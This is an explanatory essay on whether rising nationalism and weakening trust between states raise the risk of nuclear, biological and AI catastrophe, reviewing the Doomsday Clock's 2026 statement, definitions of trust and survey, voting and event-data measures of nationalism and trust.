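# Nationalism, declining trust between states, and the risk of technological catastrophe

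## The claim and the terms it depends on

Many scientists and officials believe that rising nationalism and weakening cooperation between states make catastrophes from nuclear weapons, biology and artificial intelligence (AI) more likely. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is now 85 seconds to midnight*, published on 27 January 2026, is one of the best-known statements of that belief. Albert Einstein, J. Robert Oppenheimer and University of Chicago scientists who had worked on the first atomic weapons founded the Bulletin, a nonprofit media organisation, in 1945. Two years later it introduced the Doomsday Clock, on which midnight stands for a human-made catastrophe. A panel of experts, the Science and Security Board, resets the clock every year. The setting is the panel's judgement, not a calculated probability.

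In January 2026 the panel that sets the Doomsday Clock moved it from 89 seconds before midnight to 85, the closest it has ever been. At the end of the Cold War it stood at 17 minutes, according to PBS's *'Doomsday Clock' ticks closer to midnight* (2026). The panel's reason was largely political. It wrote that Russia, China, the United States and other major countries had become "increasingly aggressive, adversarial, and nationalistic", and that their rivalry was wrecking the cooperation needed to control dangerous technologies.

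The panel's evidence came mostly from 2025. Among nuclear dangers, it cited the war in Ukraine, in which Russia had alluded to using nuclear weapons; fighting between India and Pakistan in May; Israeli and American air attacks on Iranian nuclear facilities in June; the growth of China's arsenal; and an American plan for missile interceptors in space. It also noted that New START, the last major treaty limiting deployed American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, would soon expire. In biology, it cited weakening norms against state biological weapons programmes and the lack of an international plan for "mirror life", synthetic organisms made of mirror-image molecules that might escape the normal controls on growth. It also objected that the three largest military powers were building AI into their defence sectors despite the dangers.

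The panel called the rise of autocracies a "threat accelerant" that is "not in itself an existential threat" but makes other dangers harder to reverse, because it impedes cooperation and reduces accountability. The remedies the Bulletin proposed fit this view. They include American-Russian talks on arsenals, continued observance of the moratorium on nuclear test explosions, joint measures against mirror life, and talks among Washington, Moscow and Beijing on AI in nuclear command. None of these would make any country less nationalistic. The panel seems to assume that governments can restore at least some restraint while nationalism persists. If that is right, nationalism cannot be the whole explanation for why restraint failed.

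### Nationalism and its neighbours

The panel wrote of "nationalistic autocracy" as one phenomenon, but nationalism and autocracy often occur separately. Public debate also tends to mix them with patriotism and populism.

Nationalism is the belief that one's nation deserves priority over others or is superior to them. A government that only puts its own citizens first can sign a treaty with a rival and keep it for as long as it serves those citizens, but a government convinced of its nation's superiority may refuse the same treaty because equal terms look like a humiliation. Patriotism is attachment to one's own country and implies no view of other countries, so a person can love Finland without ranking it above Sweden. Dani Nedal, who teaches nuclear politics at Carnegie Mellon University, makes roughly this distinction in *Risks From Great-Power Competition*. He does not object to "positive"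 patriotism but worries about exclusivist and racialised nationalism, which he thinks has displaced the more cosmopolitan outlook common among elites in the 1990s and early 2000s.

Populism is a style of politics that sets a virtuous people against a corrupt elite. Populists' first enemies are at home, though they can easily add foreigners and international organisations. Autocracy is a form of government in which rulers face few checks and voters cannot remove them. Measuring it is not a way to measure nationalism. Mikhail Gorbachev ran a one-party state and did more than any other Soviet leader to reassure the West. Charles de Gaulle was an elected president and a nationalist on almost any reading, and he took French forces out of NATO's integrated command in 1966.

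The panel also applies "nationalistic" to the way countries behave, which makes its claim hard to test. If a government counts as nationalist because it acts aggressively, then nationalism leads to aggression by definition, and no evidence could show otherwise. A test has to identify nationalism separately, by what voters and leaders believe or what parties promise, and then look at conduct. Leaders' rhetoric may not match their beliefs, however. According to *Trust and Missed Opportunities in International Relations*, domestic politics often encourages leaders to stoke distrust of an external enemy to legitimise their own rule, and a leader can do that without sharing the sentiment.

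### Trust, and cooperation without it

Trust between states is harder to define. *Trust in International Relations* (Haukkala, van de Wetering and Vuorelma, 2018) adopts a division of the scholarship into three approaches, which treat trust as a rational calculation, a social relationship or a psychological disposition.

The political scientist Andrew Kydd takes the rational approach. As quoted by E-International Relations, he defines trust as a belief that the other side is "willing to reciprocate cooperation", and mistrust as a belief that it would rather exploit that cooperation. Trust in this sense is an estimate of the other side's preferences. It comes in degrees and doesn't require affection. A state can trust too much or too little, and its mistrust is accurate when the other government intends to cheat.

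Aaron Hoffman defines trust more strictly than Kydd does. He says a government trusts another when it accepts a risk to its own interests because it believes the other will do what is right. As Haukkala and colleagues explain, Hoffman calls this the fiduciary approach. The trusted government is like a trustee, who has a duty to the person whose property he manages. Suppose a state pulls its missiles back from a border and leaves itself open to attack. In Kydd's sense, it trusts its neighbour if it thinks the neighbour would rather have peace at the border than successfully seize territory. In Hoffman's sense, it must also think the neighbour feels obliged not to exploit its vulnerability.

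For the claim about catastrophe, a definition of trust close to Kydd's is enough. One government trusts another when it believes the other prefers mutual restraint to exploiting it, and shows this belief by making itself vulnerable to the other. The definition requires vulnerability because governments talk freely of trust and risk nothing by doing so.

Other scholars use "trust" differently. Brian Rathbun writes of "generalised trust", a readiness to expect good faith from any partner, which some statesmen have and others lack. Ku and Mitzen (2022), in *The Dark Matter of World Politics*, describe confidence in the international system as a whole, which they distinguish from trust between leaders. Either can change without the other. For example, faith in the United Nations could collapse without changing Washington's estimate of Beijing's intentions.

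Trust is also distinct from cooperation. Two governments that expect the worst of each other may both keep an agreement because each fears retaliation, or because inspectors would catch cheating in time. In *Trust and Hedging in International Relations*, Stiles examined several centuries of dealings between Europe's microstates and their partners. Most of the microstates hedged by agreeing only to arrangements with opt-out clauses, a large say in joint decisions, and expiry dates. Stiles concludes that trust is neither essential for cooperation nor a guarantee of protection. The finding shows that low trust does not always prevent agreement, although a microstate's negotiations with its neighbour differ considerably from negotiations between two nuclear powers over warheads.

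Agreements may come before trust, though people assume the reverse. Hoffman argues in *Building Trust* that trusting relationships grow out of agreements, provided the agreements guarantee each government a voice in collective decisions and offer concessions that placate its opponents at home. If so, the lack of good agreements is partly a cause of mistrust as well as a result of it.

Trust still matters. *Trust and Missed Opportunities in International Relations* is about states that have compatible preferences but fail to cooperate because policymakers misread each other's motives. In such cases, more accurate beliefs would have been enough for them to cooperate. According to *Trust, but Verify*, a collection on the Cold War, the limited trust that Washington and Moscow developed in the 1970s eased tension and made advances in arms control possible. It also unsettled smaller states that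 relied on either superpower for protection, so trust between rivals can weaken trust between allies.

### What a risk factor is

Toby Ord's term "risk factor" is a more exact counterpart to the panel's phrase "threat accelerant". Ord, an Oxford philosopher who wrote *The Precipice* (2020), explained the term in an interview with Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*. An existential risk, in his usage, is a threat such as an asteroid or a supervolcano that could itself destroy humanity or its long-term potential. A risk factor is a condition that raises the total danger by making other threats worse. Its size is the amount by which the total risk over the coming century would fall if the condition were removed and nothing else changed. Ord's main example is war between great powers. He thinks that a world certain to avoid it would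 cooperate more and build fewer weapons, and would therefore be safer from several technologies.

The same test works for catastrophes short of extinction, which most people who worry about nationalism also have in mind. Risk factors overlap, so their sizes can't be added together to get a total. Removing nationalism, for example, would reduce the danger less if great-power war had already been removed. The size of a factor also depends on the size of the risks it acts on. If the technologies in question were not very dangerous, nationalism would matter little as a risk factor, however much it damaged diplomacy.

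Ord called the concept "a dangerous observation" because almost anything people value, such as education, can qualify as a factor that lowers risk, and efforts then drift away from specific and neglected dangers. This problem is more likely to arise with nationalism than with war, because nationalism touches most of politics and it is unclear what the imaginary button would remove. It might remove the belief in national superiority, the nationalist leaders now in office, or national loyalty altogether, and the results would be very different.

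### The chain and its weak points

With the terms fixed, the claim is a sequence of four causal links:

1. Nationalist politics makes a government's conduct abroad more hostile.
2. Hostile conduct makes other governments mistrust it.
3. Mistrust prevents restraint or destroys it, whether the restraint is a treaty, an inspection scheme or an informal limit.
4. Without restraint, catastrophe becomes more likely.

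Nedal comes close to asserting the whole claim. He argues that exclusivist nationalism strengthens the drive to compete and undermines the trust and empathy that governments need to solve problems of monitoring, enforcement and bargaining. Governments that fear a rival will later exploit any advantage focus on who gains more from a deal, and so fail to agree on deals that would benefit everyone. He concludes that urging leaders with this fear to think about the long term may make them less cooperative, because that is when they expect to be exploited.

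Each step in the claim could be wrong. Nationalism would not produce hostile conduct if nationalist leaders mostly turned inward, or if they threatened and attacked no more often than other leaders in similar circumstances. Some may use fierce language as an easy substitute for action.

Hostile conduct might leave mistrust unchanged, either because the rival already believed the worst or because it dismissed the hostility as meant for domestic voters. A foreign ministry that knows why leaders stoke fear of outsiders has good reason to discount what they say at rallies, but much less reason to discount a troop movement.

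States that mistrust each other can still show restraint where interests, inspection or hedged agreements take the place of trust. The step from mistrust to failed restraint is probably the most contested in the sequence. The last step, from failed restraint to catastrophe, is not certain either. Treaties can lapse without disaster because deterrence may hold, a government may impose safety rules on its own laboratories for its own reasons, and some agreements restrain nobody even while they are in force. Laboratory accidents and false warnings of attack can also happen when states are on good terms.

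Effects shrink as they pass along a sequence like this. Suppose, for illustration, that nationalist politics raises the probability of hostile conduct by 50 percentage points, hostile conduct raises the probability of mistrust by 50 points, and mistrust raises the probability that restraint fails by 50 points. If nationalism acts only through this route, it raises the probability of failed restraint by 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5 points. If failed restraint adds two points to the probability of catastrophe, nationalism adds 0.25 points. In the interview with Ord, Wiblin suggested that people are drawn to stories in which several things go wrong and may find them more likely as details accumulate, although each added condition makes the story less likely.

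The calculation leaves out ways that nationalism could raise the risk without going through the four links, and these could be important. A nationalist government may quit an agreement with a partner it trusts because it objects to outside constraints in principle. It may also cut funds for international bodies or ignore their experts. Such effects would make nationalism more dangerous than the four links imply, and trust less central to the explanation.

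### Causes that run backwards, and causes in common

Hostility abroad can also increase nationalism at home. Russia's invasion in 2022 strengthened national feeling in Ukraine, but that feeling did not cause the invasion. Where threats come first, a link between nationalist governments and dangerous regions reflects the effect of the threats more than the effect of nationalism. Nationalism and hostility can also increase each other, so that each round of hostility leads to more. To separate the two effects, a researcher needs to know whether nationalism or hostility came first, or needs cases where a nationalist took power almost by chance.

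Nationalism and danger may also share a cause, most often said to be a shift in power between states. As one state rises and another declines, the first may demand more deference while the second grows anxious about its standing, and both may turn nationalist and arm themselves. Nedal similarly argues that status anxiety feeds exclusivist politics within countries and competition between them. He also traces part of the backlash to globalisation's failure to bring most societies the benefits they expected. If causes like these are mostly responsible for the danger, replacing a nationalist leader with a milder one would change the tone of diplomacy but leave much of the danger in place.

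The events that the Bulletin's panel listed for 2025 cannot show whether nationalism was the cause. Nationalist politics, regional wars and arms build-ups intensified together, as one would expect if nationalism caused the other two, if they caused nationalism, or if changes in power caused all three.

### Three rival views

On one view, interests and verification decide whether states cooperate, and trust is mostly a by-product. A government restrains itself when restraint serves its interests and when it can detect cheating early enough to respond. Stiles's work on microstates supports this, as does Hoffman's argument that agreement can precede trust. People who hold this view would work on inspection methods and exit clauses rather than wait for goodwill.

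Others think a technological lead is safer than cooperation. They argue that a state well ahead of its rivals has time to be careful, can deter attack and can set terms, whereas mutual restraint rewards whichever party cheats. Nuclear history gives some support to both views. Nine countries have the bomb, though experts in the 1950s and 1960s expected 20 or 30. Nedal attributes the lower number partly to American primacy and partly to cooperation between Washington and Moscow.

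The remaining objection is that nationalism can also reduce danger. People who feel they belong to one nation may be more willing to pay taxes or accept quarantine for the sake of strangers, and pandemic defence needs both. A leader who expects any retreat to anger nationalists has a reason not to start a crisis he might have to back out of. National feeling makes a threatened country harder to conquer. Leaders with nationalist credentials can sometimes make concessions that would ruin other leaders politically, as de Gaulle did when he accepted Algerian independence in 1962.

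## How nationalism and trust between states are measured, and what the measures show

To test whether nationalism leads to mistrust, researchers have to measure the two separately. They have measured nationalism fairly well. Where surveys go back to the 1990s, popular attitudes have mostly changed little, and in a few places have become less nationalistic, while nationalist parties have won more votes and more power. Trust between states is harder to measure. Many indices track how governments vote, trade, threaten and cooperate, but almost none record what one government believes about another's intentions.

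### What people believe about their own nation

The International Social Survey Programme (ISSP) is a group of national survey organisations that ask the same questions in each member country. It asked a set of questions about national identity in 1995, 2003, 2013 and 2023. The first survey covered 23 countries and the next two covered 33 each, according to Policy Options.

Coenders, Lubbers and Scheepers (2020), in *Nationalism in Europe*, used three of these questions to compare 20 European countries up to 2013. Respondents said how far they agreed that they would rather be citizens of their own country than of any other, that the world would be better if other people were more like their compatriots, and that people should support their country even when it is in the wrong. The average was 3.23 on a scale from 1 to 5, which is slight agreement. The Dutch scored lowest, at 2.78.

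The European average hardly changed in 18 years. Scores tended to fall in countries where they began high and rise where they began low, but these shifts were much smaller than the lasting differences between countries. Coenders and colleagues also found that nationalism was stronger in countries where radical right parties were stronger, but when those parties gained votes within a country, nationalist attitudes there did not generally rise.

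People's answers to the three questions are not very consistent with each other. Cronbach's alpha, a statistic that measures this consistency, was 0.57, and researchers usually hope for 0.7 or more. For example, someone may prefer to be Danish because Denmark is a comfortable place to live, without thinking Danes are superior to anyone. Random error of this kind matters less for national averages, where much of it cancels out, than for comparisons between individuals.

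*Can Social Identity Theory Address the Measurement Tangle* (Mader, 2025) examined the wording of the ISSP questions and showed that researchers have variously used the same question to measure nationalism, patriotism or national pride. Two studies can therefore report largely unrelated trends in "nationalism".

The European comparison ends before the Brexit referendum, Donald Trump's first election and the pandemic, but the 2023 questions were asked after all three. The ISSP release covers 29 countries, including the United States, Russia, India and Israel, but not China or Britain. The final version was published only in March 2026, according to the Institute for Social Research in Zagreb, which collected the Croatian data.

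Recent surveys suggest that nationalist sentiment in Britain has weakened. The share of people who would rather be citizens of Britain than of any other country fell from 69% in 1995 to 49% in 2023, The Independent reported. Pride in the country's history fell from 83% to 64%. Over a ten-year period that included the vote to leave the European Union, people also became less likely to think Britain better than other countries and less likely to think that being "truly British" depends on birth or ancestry, according to NatCen's *British Social Attitudes 41* (2024).

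The choice of starting year affects how steep the British decline looks. The share of people who took pride in the way British democracy worked fell 16 points, from 69% in 2013 to 53% in 2023, according to NatCen's *More people now take an inclusive approach to who can call themselves British*. But the share in 1995 was 60%, so the fall over the whole period was only 7 points. Part of the later decline was a return from an unusually high level in 2013, the year after the London Olympics.

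Gallup measures patriotism in the United States by asking people how proud they are to be American. In 2023, 39% were "extremely proud", one point above the previous year's record low, according to the Washington Examiner's *Extreme pride in country remains ‘essentially unchanged’ from 2022 low* (2023). National averages can hide partisan differences, as in Gallup's 2025 poll, where 92% of Republicans but only 36% of Democrats were extremely or very proud.

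China matters more for the argument about catastrophe, and the evidence there is thinner. Alastair Iain Johnston, a political scientist at Harvard, noted that research on Chinese nationalism had generally lacked an earlier baseline. ChinaFile's *Surprise Findings* explains that he had one from a survey of Beijing residents he had worked on with Peking University since 1998. The answers from 2002 to 2015 suggest that nationalism in the capital was declining, and nationwide surveys seemed to show the same trend, according to The China Project's *Do we really need to worry so much about Chinese nationalism?* Older people were more nationalistic than the young. Eurasia Review's *Why Young Chinese Aren’t Nationalistic* quotes Johnston's conclusion that rising popular nationalism may not be a critically important constraint on Chinese foreign policy.

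In the later years of that survey, China was building artificial islands in the South China Sea and sending more patrols to islands that Japan controls. If Johnston's figures are right, a rise in popular nationalism did not push the government into this. But the survey covered only Beijing, the data end in 2015, and people in an authoritarian state may answer cautiously. A survey of residents also cannot show what the country's leaders believe, and they may well be more nationalistic than the public.

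The widest comparison, *Is nationalism on the rise* (Bieber, 2018), compiles surveys on five attitudes: distrust of people of other nationalities, national pride, the wish that countries would deal with their own problems, refusal to see oneself as a citizen of the world, and, in Africa, stronger attachment to an ethnic group than to the state. On average, none of these attitudes changed much between the mid-2000s and the mid-2010s, but there were exceptions in some countries. For example, rejection of the label "citizen of the world" fell in Germany and Morocco and rose in China and Jordan.

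All five measures are proxies, and some are poor ones. Hungarians and Greeks were the most isolationist respondents in 2016, probably because the European Union had been putting pressure on both countries. A Greek who resented his country's creditors did not necessarily think Greeks were superior to other people.

### Votes and governments

Elections show a clearer change. *Is nationalism on the rise* records 46.2% for the far-right candidate in Austria's 2016 presidential election and 33.9% for Marine Le Pen in France in 2017. That same year, Alternative for Germany (AfD) won 12.6% and entered the federal parliament. Some nationalist parties lost support, such as the UK Independence Party, which collapsed to 1.8%. Since then the rise has continued in several of these countries. Le Pen took 41.5% in 2022, Austria's Freedom Party came first in the 2024 parliamentary election with about 29%,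 and the AfD won 20.8% in 2025.

Bieber argues that votes changed much more than attitudes because politics became more polarised and voters gave nationalist concerns a higher priority. Suppose that 30% of voters hold nationalist views throughout. If a third of them vote on those views at one election and two-thirds at the next, the nationalist party's share doubles from 10% to 20% without anyone changing their views. The German evidence fits this account. Hostility to immigrants and support for authoritarian ideas mostly declined in the decade before 2016, while the willingness to use force increased.

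Votes can also overstate how nationalist voters are. Narendra Modi's Bharatiya Janata Party is Hindu nationalist, but in 2014 it campaigned mainly on the economy and played down its nationalism. Bieber points out that Indians rated Modi's handling of relations with Pakistan lower than his other policies. A nationalist may win for reasons that have little to do with nationalism, but he will still control the army.

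For this reason, some researchers measure what parties stand for instead of what their voters think. The largest such effort is V-Party, a dataset from the V-Dem Institute in Gothenburg. Country experts rate parties' positions at elections from 1970 to 2019, and a statistical model combines the ratings, adjusting for how strict or lenient each expert is. In one question, experts rate how far a party's leaders promote the cultural superiority of a social group or of the whole nation, which is close to nationalism as defined here. But the ratings are informed opinions, and experts may rate a party's ideas as more nationalistic because they know it has behaved aggressively.

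Counts of governments are simpler and cruder, and most of them count populists. Jordan Kyle and Limor Gultchin, in a 2018 report for the Tony Blair Institute, found that the number of populists in power worldwide rose from four in 1990 to 20 in 2018. Manuel Funke, Moritz Schularick and Christoph Trebesch studied 60 countries from 1900 to 2020 and found that the share governed by populists reached a record in 2018, at more than a quarter. Both counts include left-wing leaders such as Hugo Chávez, whose enemies were chiefly the rich, and omit nationalists who are not populists, such as Xi Jinping. Counting governments also gives Hungary the same weight as the United States.

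In a review of the academic literature, Mylonas and Tudor judged nationalism more relevant to politics than it had been in half a century. That can be true even if ordinary people are no more nationalistic than their parents were. The first link in the chain concerns what governments do, so it depends more on who holds office than on the average citizen's views. Stable public attitudes suggest that an election could reverse the change without millions of people having to be persuaded first.

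### Public opinion and votes at the United Nations

Surveys about other countries are the most familiar evidence on trust. The Pew Research Center (2024) interviewed 24,674 people outside the United States for its 2023 study of national identity, and regularly uses similar samples to ask about foreign countries and their leaders. One of its standard questions is whether people have confidence in a leader to do the right thing in world affairs, which is close to Hoffman's definition of trust. In spring 2025, a median of 34% across 24 countries had such confidence in Trump.

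The obvious weakness of these surveys is that they poll the public rather than the officials who negotiate treaties. Ministers have intelligence reports and years of dealings with their counterparts, while most respondents rely on the news. Public opinion of a country can also swing when its leader changes, even though its arsenal and interests stay the same.

The simplest measure based on governments' votes in the UN General Assembly is the share of resolutions on which two states vote alike, but that share depends heavily on the agenda. Two states that always agree about decolonisation and always disagree about disarmament will vote alike half the time in a session with ten resolutions on each. If the next session has five on decolonisation and 15 on disarmament, they will vote alike a quarter of the time, although neither has changed its position.

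In 2017, Michael Bailey, Anton Strezhnev and Erik Voeten published a method for telling a change in a government's position from a change in the UN General Assembly's agenda. Their model gives each state an ideal point, θ, on a single political scale in a given year. The state's support for a resolution is βθ plus random error, where β shows how strongly, and in which direction, the resolution divides the two ends of the scale. A state votes no if its support falls below one threshold, yes if it is above a higher one, and abstains in between. The Assembly passes many of the same resolutions year after year, and the researchers separate the two kinds of change by holding β and the thresholds fixed for those resolutions.

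On this scale the United States is near one extreme, far from both Russia and China. Russia moved towards the Western states after the Soviet collapse and later moved away again. The distance between two states' ideal points is probably the best long-run measure of their political disagreement, but most of the resolutions are not binding, and two governments can disagree about Palestine for decades without either expecting the other to attack. Voting scores also don't reflect a state's withdrawal from other international organisations.

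### Events in the news

Event data measure day-to-day conduct more directly. Software extracts records of who did what to whom from news reports. The Integrated Crisis Early Warning System (ICEWS), which began as an American defence project, drew on about 300 publishers. It scored each kind of action from −10 (such as using conventional military force) to 10 (such as demobilising troops).

*Measuring International Relations using Latent Network Approach* (Lamberova 2020) turns the ICEWS reports for 1996 to 2016 into yearly scores for pairs of countries. For each kind of action, it divides the number of times one country did it to another by the highest number for any pair that year, then multiplies the result by the action's intensity as a fraction of ten. If one government threatened another ten times, the highest count for any pair was 40, and the intensity was −4, the hostility score for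 threats would be 10/40 × 4/10, or 0.1. If a different pair then had a crisis with 80 threats, the first pair's score would drop to 0.05 even though its own behaviour hadn't changed.

She found that countries that do many friendly things to each other also do many hostile things, because they interact more overall. When she tried to summarise all actions on a single scale, expressing accord and threatening military force both moved the score in the same direction. The raw data therefore mainly measured how much contact countries had with each other.

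Lamberova dealt with this by predicting how much friendly activity a pair of states should have, given its hostile activity, and subtracting that from the actual amount. A positive score means that relations are friendlier than expected for the amount of contact. This is a sensible way to compare pairs within a year, but it is much less useful for detecting a general decline, because the prediction is refitted each year. If hostile acts doubled everywhere and friendly acts stayed the same, the scores would hardly change.

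News-based data have other gaps. Reporters pay more attention to rich countries, so a lack of reports about a poor country may not mean that nothing happened there. Reporters also miss secret dealings, which are often the ones that matter for trust between states.

The Geopolitical Risk Index, which the economists Dario Caldara and Matteo Iacoviello published in its current form in 2022, is the share of articles in ten American, British and Canadian newspapers that mention war, terrorism, military build-ups or nuclear threats. It is scaled so that the average for 1985 to 2019 is 100. Its highest monthly value since 1985 followed the attacks of 11 September 2001, and it rose sharply again when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. The index does not measure trust between states, so it can rise when trust has not fallen. Al-Qaeda was not a state, and in the weeks after the 2001 attacks Russia and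 several other rivals offered Washington help.

### Indices of cooperation and fragmentation

Other researchers combine many data series into a single number. The World Economic Forum and the consultancy McKinsey produce the Global Cooperation Barometer, which has about 40 indicators in five groups: trade and capital, innovation and technology, climate and natural capital, health, and peace and security. They track each indicator from 2012 and scale it so that its 2020 value is 1. In the January 2026 edition, overall cooperation was roughly steady, and peace and security deteriorated the most.

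A steady total is therefore weak evidence about the danger of war. More cross-border data traffic can offset more fighting in the average, and an increase in students abroad does not slow a missile programme. The peace and security group is the part relevant to the argument about catastrophe, but it consists mostly of outcomes, such as conflicts and refugees.

In *Are We Fragmented Yet?* (2024), Jesús Fernández-Villaverde, Tomohide Mineyama and Dongho Song extract a common trend from measures of trade, finance, migration and politics, using a model that lets the weight of each measure change over time. They find that the world economy has been fragmenting since the financial crisis of 2008. This makes it harder to blame the fragmentation on the nationalist leaders of the 2010s, most of whom took office after it began. But banks and companies also cut back abroad after 2008 because they had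 lost money, and a common trend cannot separate that from the effects of political mistrust.

### Agreement, exposure and belief

Governments make formal commitments deliberately, but measures of these commitments and of security policy are imperfect guides to trust between states. The older standard measure, the S-score, compares two states' alliances. Lamberova notes that it barely varies over time, even when relations between the states change sharply. *Measuring state security relationships* (2025) introduced a newer measure, the security position score, which describes states' foreign policies on security. Both scores concern policy, and two states may hold similar security positions because they share an enemy, whatever they think of each other.

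The University of Tübingen's *Dataset on Confidence-Building Measures* covers every pair of states with a history of rivalry from 1945 to 2006. It lists 303 treaties and international organisations that serve to reduce fear or misreading. Researchers read each text and graded its expected effectiveness on a five-point scale. They also published the passage that decided each grade so that others can check it.

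A high grade shows that an agreement's text is strong, but not whether the parties complied with it. The data also end too early to include New START or its expiry in 2026. The number of agreements is hard to interpret too, because a new agreement may be a sign of growing trust or of growing fear. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 because the Cuban missile crisis had frightened them a few months earlier.

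Moyer, Sweijs and colleagues (2017), in *Appendix to Interdependence and Power in a Globalized World*, combine trade, trade agreements, aid, arms transfers, alliances, diplomatic missions and shared membership of international organisations into an index of ties between states. They built it to show how much influence one state could have over another, and exposure is the right thing to measure for that purpose.

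Moyer and colleagues go further with trade agreements and treat deep ones as evidence of trust. Deep agreements usually contain clauses that let a party suspend its obligations. They think states would not accept so little protection against a partner's default unless they trusted the partner. Stiles reads such clauses as a sign of distrust, because a state that insists on an exit is protecting itself against its partner. Both readings are reasonable, since in most treaties the clause protects each party if it wants to leave and exposes it if its partner does.

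A measure of trust between states is valid if it captures one government's belief that another prefers mutual restraint to exploiting it. Researchers can observe agreement, hostility and exposure, but each is compatible with quite different beliefs. For example, a government may trade heavily with a country it mistrusts because its own companies and voters want the goods.

Measures of mistrust can also make the reasoning circular. If a researcher uses broken agreements to measure mistrust, mistrust will always appear to break agreements. Similarly, an index of mistrust that includes arms spending cannot show that mistrust causes arms races. Researchers need separate evidence of officials' beliefs, such as intelligence estimates and records of private meetings, which governments usually keep closed for decades.

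### The United States and China, 2014 to 2024

The measures can diverge widely, as they do for the United States and China. The table compares Pew's surveys of American opinion, the US Census Bureau's figures for trade in goods, and the state of the military channels the two governments set up to avoid accidents.

| Year | Americans with an unfavourable view of China | Trade in goods | Military channels |
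|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 55% | about $590 billion | New agreements on notice of major activities and on encounters at sea and in the air |
| 2017 | 47% | about $635 billion | New dialogue between the two joint staffs |
| 2022 | 82% | about $690 billion | China cancels several sets of talks in August |
| 2024 | 81% | about $580 billion | Talks resume |

Opinion, military talks and trade all improved from 2014 to 2017. In 2022 the three measures conflicted. Opinion had fallen sharply, and Beijing cancelled military talks after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, but trade reached a record. By 2024 the military talks had resumed, trade had fallen from its 2022 level, and opinion had barely changed.

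Even the trade figures can be read in two ways. US trade with China was worth about the same in dollars in 2024 as in 2014, which suggests continuity. But American trade with the rest of the world had grown, so China's share of the total had dropped from about 15% to about 11%, which suggests that the two economies were slowly separating.

None of the three picked up what may have been the most important change, which was in how the US government judged other states' intentions. In December 2017 its National Security Strategy declared that China and Russia wanted to shape a world opposed to American values and interests. American opinion of China that year was the most favourable in the table. The strategy was partly rhetoric, and officials had reasons to emphasise the threat, but the tariffs and technology controls that followed suggest they meant it. Anyone relying on surveys would have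 dated the loss of trust two or three years too late.

### Inferring trust from the absence of hedging

Keating and Ruzicka, in *Trusting relationships in international politics*, propose identifying trust by looking at hedging, the precautions a state takes in case its partner lets it down. They reject three signs of trust that scholars commonly use: cooperation, talk of trust, and the calculated acceptance of vulnerability. Their argument depends on a distinction between trust and confidence. For example, a government may be confident its partner will comply because inspectors would catch any cheating, whereas a government that trusts its partner does not feel it needs the inspectors.

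The proposal has a practical advantage because precautions cost money and leave evidence. A researcher would choose an area in which one state could badly hurt another, list the protections the exposed state could afford, such as alternative suppliers, reserve forces, inspections and exit clauses, and see which it adopts. If the state voluntarily gave some of them up over the years, that would suggest growing trust.

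Canada and the United States are a good test because most people would call their relationship trusting. An 1817 agreement limited warships on the Great Lakes, and by the 1920s both countries took pride in their undefended border. Yet in 1921 a Canadian officer, James Sutherland Brown, drew up a plan to send troops into northern American cities to delay an invasion. American officers also had a plan for war with the British Empire, approved in 1930, that included attacks on Canada and stayed secret until 1974. A researcher in the 1930s would have seen little hedging on the border and overestimated how much the two countries trusted each other.

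The significance of these plans is debatable, because staff officers routinely prepare for unlikely wars and a precautionary plan on paper takes little effort. Stronger evidence comes from the late 1950s, when the two countries placed their air defences under a joint command, NORAD, with an American commander and a Canadian deputy. The Canadian government is very unlikely to have agreed to this if it expected American aggression.

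Canada may have had little choice, however, because it has about a tenth of the population of the United States and could not have defended itself against its neighbour at a bearable cost. When protection would be futile, a state may forgo it more out of resignation than trust. The test therefore works only where a state could protect itself and chooses not to.

Canada's new precautions in 2025 were a fairly good sign that its government had become less sure of the United States. After Trump imposed tariffs and spoke of making Canada the 51st American state, the Canadian government reviewed its order for American F-35 fighters and signed a security and defence partnership with the European Union. In Pew's surveys, the share of Canadians with a favourable view of the United States fell from 54% to 34%, and 59% named it as the greatest threat to their country. But NORAD continued, and the United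 States remained by far the largest buyer of Canadian exports, so a measure of how much Canada relied on the United States would have shown a close relationship under some strain.

Trust is harder to measure between hostile nuclear powers. The United States and China hedged against each other with submarines, missiles and spies in every year of the table above, so a strict test that rules out any hedging would find no trust in either 2014 or 2024. The definition used here is less strict and allows for degrees of trust. A state that withdraws missiles from a border but insists on inspections has accepted some exposure, even though it has kept a hedge. For such rivals, the most informative signs are probably changes in precautions that are hard to give up and slow to restore, such as forces stationed within striking distance of the other side.

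## What nationalism does to a state's conduct abroad

Much of the theory linking nationalist politics to hostile conduct abroad goes back to *Hypotheses on Nationalism and War* (1994), in which the American political scientist Stephen Van Evera asked why some nationalisms lead to war and others do not. He called a movement nationalist if its members give their first loyalty to their nation and want it to have its own state. Much of humanity fits that description and lives at peace, so the definition predicts little by itself. Van Evera thought the danger depended on whether the nation already has a state, what it wants for members who live outside that state, whether it accepts other nations' right to independence, and how it treats minorities at home.

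### How nationalist beliefs could lead to conflict

Nationalists often teach a history in which their own nation was braver and more innocent than it was, and its neighbours were worse. People who have forgotten the harm their nation did to a neighbour will mistake the neighbour's precautions for malice, and those who overrate their nation will expect to win quickly. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 seems to fit this pattern. Seven months earlier, Vladimir Putin had published an essay claiming that Russians and Ukrainians were one people. Moscow expected the Ukrainian state to collapse, and its army set out with supplies for a short campaign. Poor intelligence may also explain the miscalculation, but officers are less likely to report that a country will resist when their leader has declared that it isn't a real country.

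Leaders can also stir up nationalism for their own purposes and then struggle to contain it. Schrock-Jacobson (2012), in *The Violent Consequences of the Nation*, describes "nationalist bidding wars", in which politicians compete to sound toughest. She argues that nationalist persuasion campaigns also create domestic groups that favour war, give governments an excuse to suppress their opponents, and provoke the foreigners they name as enemies. A leader who has told voters that a disputed island is sacred will lose a lot of political support if he gives it up, even if he never cared about it himself.

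Neither side has to plan an escalation of this kind. Gruffydd-Jones's *Dangerous Days* (2017) describes one from August 2016 that began between India and Pakistan and spread to Afghanistan. Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, dedicated his independence day speech to the freedom of Kashmir from Indian rule. The next day, India's independence day, Narendra Modi replied by criticising Pakistani operations in the province of Balochistan. Protesters there burned Indian flags. On Afghanistan's independence day, Afghans angry about those protests stormed a border gate and burned a Pakistani flag. Pakistan closed the crossing for almost two weeks, which stopped trade, and Afghanistan expelled 250 Pakistani workers.

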